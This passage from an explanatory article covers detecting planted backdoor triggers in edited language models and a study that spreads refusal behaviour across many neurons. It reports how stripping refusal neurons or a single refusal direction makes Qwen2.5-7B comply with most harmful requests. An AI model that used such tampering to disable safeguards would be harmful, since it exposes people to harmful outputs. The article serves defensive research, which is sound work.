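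The test was also fairly easy. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, so the test models closely resembled the ones used to build the detector. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edits. It would also have to withstand an adaptive attack by someone who knows which measures it uses.

Other precautions don't depend on recognising a suspicious neuron. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the original it claims to be based on, because ordinary retraining changes many weights while a planted trigger changes a few by a lot. A signed record can show who released a model and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether it was safe to begin with. If a model can run commands, Zeng and colleagues recommend limiting its access to passwords and important systems, and having a person approve actions with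 serious consequences.

The detector's approach could also help investigate accidental triggers. Unlike neuron coverage, it considers the weights, so it could narrow down which dormant neurons in an ordinary network are worth checking with a verifier.

### Spreading refusals over many neurons

Spare neurons can also protect a model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals often depend largely on a small number of neurons. Someone with the weights can then disable the refusals by removing those neurons. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by spreading refusals over many neurons in *No Single Neuron of Failure*.

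The method first estimates how much each neuron contributes to refusals. During retraining, it keeps the 8,000 largest contributors at zero and randomly silences 15% of the others at each step. The model has to learn to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones using the neurons that remain. After retraining, all the neurons are available again.

To explain why this should help, Xie and colleagues treat the tendency to refuse as a sum of contributions cᵢ from individual neurons. The model refuses as long as the sum is positive. Removing any K neurons can lower the sum by at most √(K · Σcᵢ²).

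Suppose that the contributions add up to 10. If four neurons contribute 2.5 each, the squares add up to 25, and removing four neurons can lower the total by up to √(4 · 25) = 10, which is all of it. If 1,000 neurons contribute 0.01 each, the squares add up to only 0.1, and removing four can lower the total by at most about 0.63. The actual loss would be 0.04, far below that limit. Random silencing during training favours the second arrangement, because the sum varies less when no single contribution is large.

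The calculation assumes that contributions add up and that removing some neurons doesn't change what the others do, so Xie and colleagues present it as a local explanation, not a guarantee for the whole model.

The experiments give stronger support. The researchers repeatedly located and removed the neurons most important for refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Refusals fell to a set threshold after they removed 183 neurons from the original model and 8,004 from the retrained one. In a separate test that removed about 3,700 neurons, the original complied with 279 of 313 harmful requests and the retrained model with 9. Retraining did not lower the model's scores on science and mathematics questions, but the share of harmless prompts it wrongly refused rose from 4.0% to 4.8%.

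That last check matters because a model can look safe by refusing nearly everything. When the researchers kept only 1,000 neurons at zero during retraining, the model complied with none of the harmful requests in the same removal test but answered only 32.5% of harmless ones.

The protection can fail almost entirely if an attacker removes a direction, meaning one particular combination of neuron activity, instead of separate neurons. When a single direction associated with refusing was removed, the retrained Qwen2.5-7B complied with 289 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 299 for the original. Retraining did help LLaMA-3.2-3B against this attack, reducing the number from 133 to 17. The neurons in the Qwen model apparently still send much of the refusal signal along one shared direction, so they are closer to copies of one safeguard than to many independent ones.

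These tests all involve tampering with the model, so they don't show that spreading refusals also protects against adversarial prompts. To resist such prompts, a model might need independent features of the kind Suri and Evans had in mind.

A neuron that responds to a planted trigger and a neuron that backs up refusals can both look redundant, since removing either may change almost nothing on ordinary inputs. To tell them apart before pruning, we would need to know which inputs activate them and what they add to the output.
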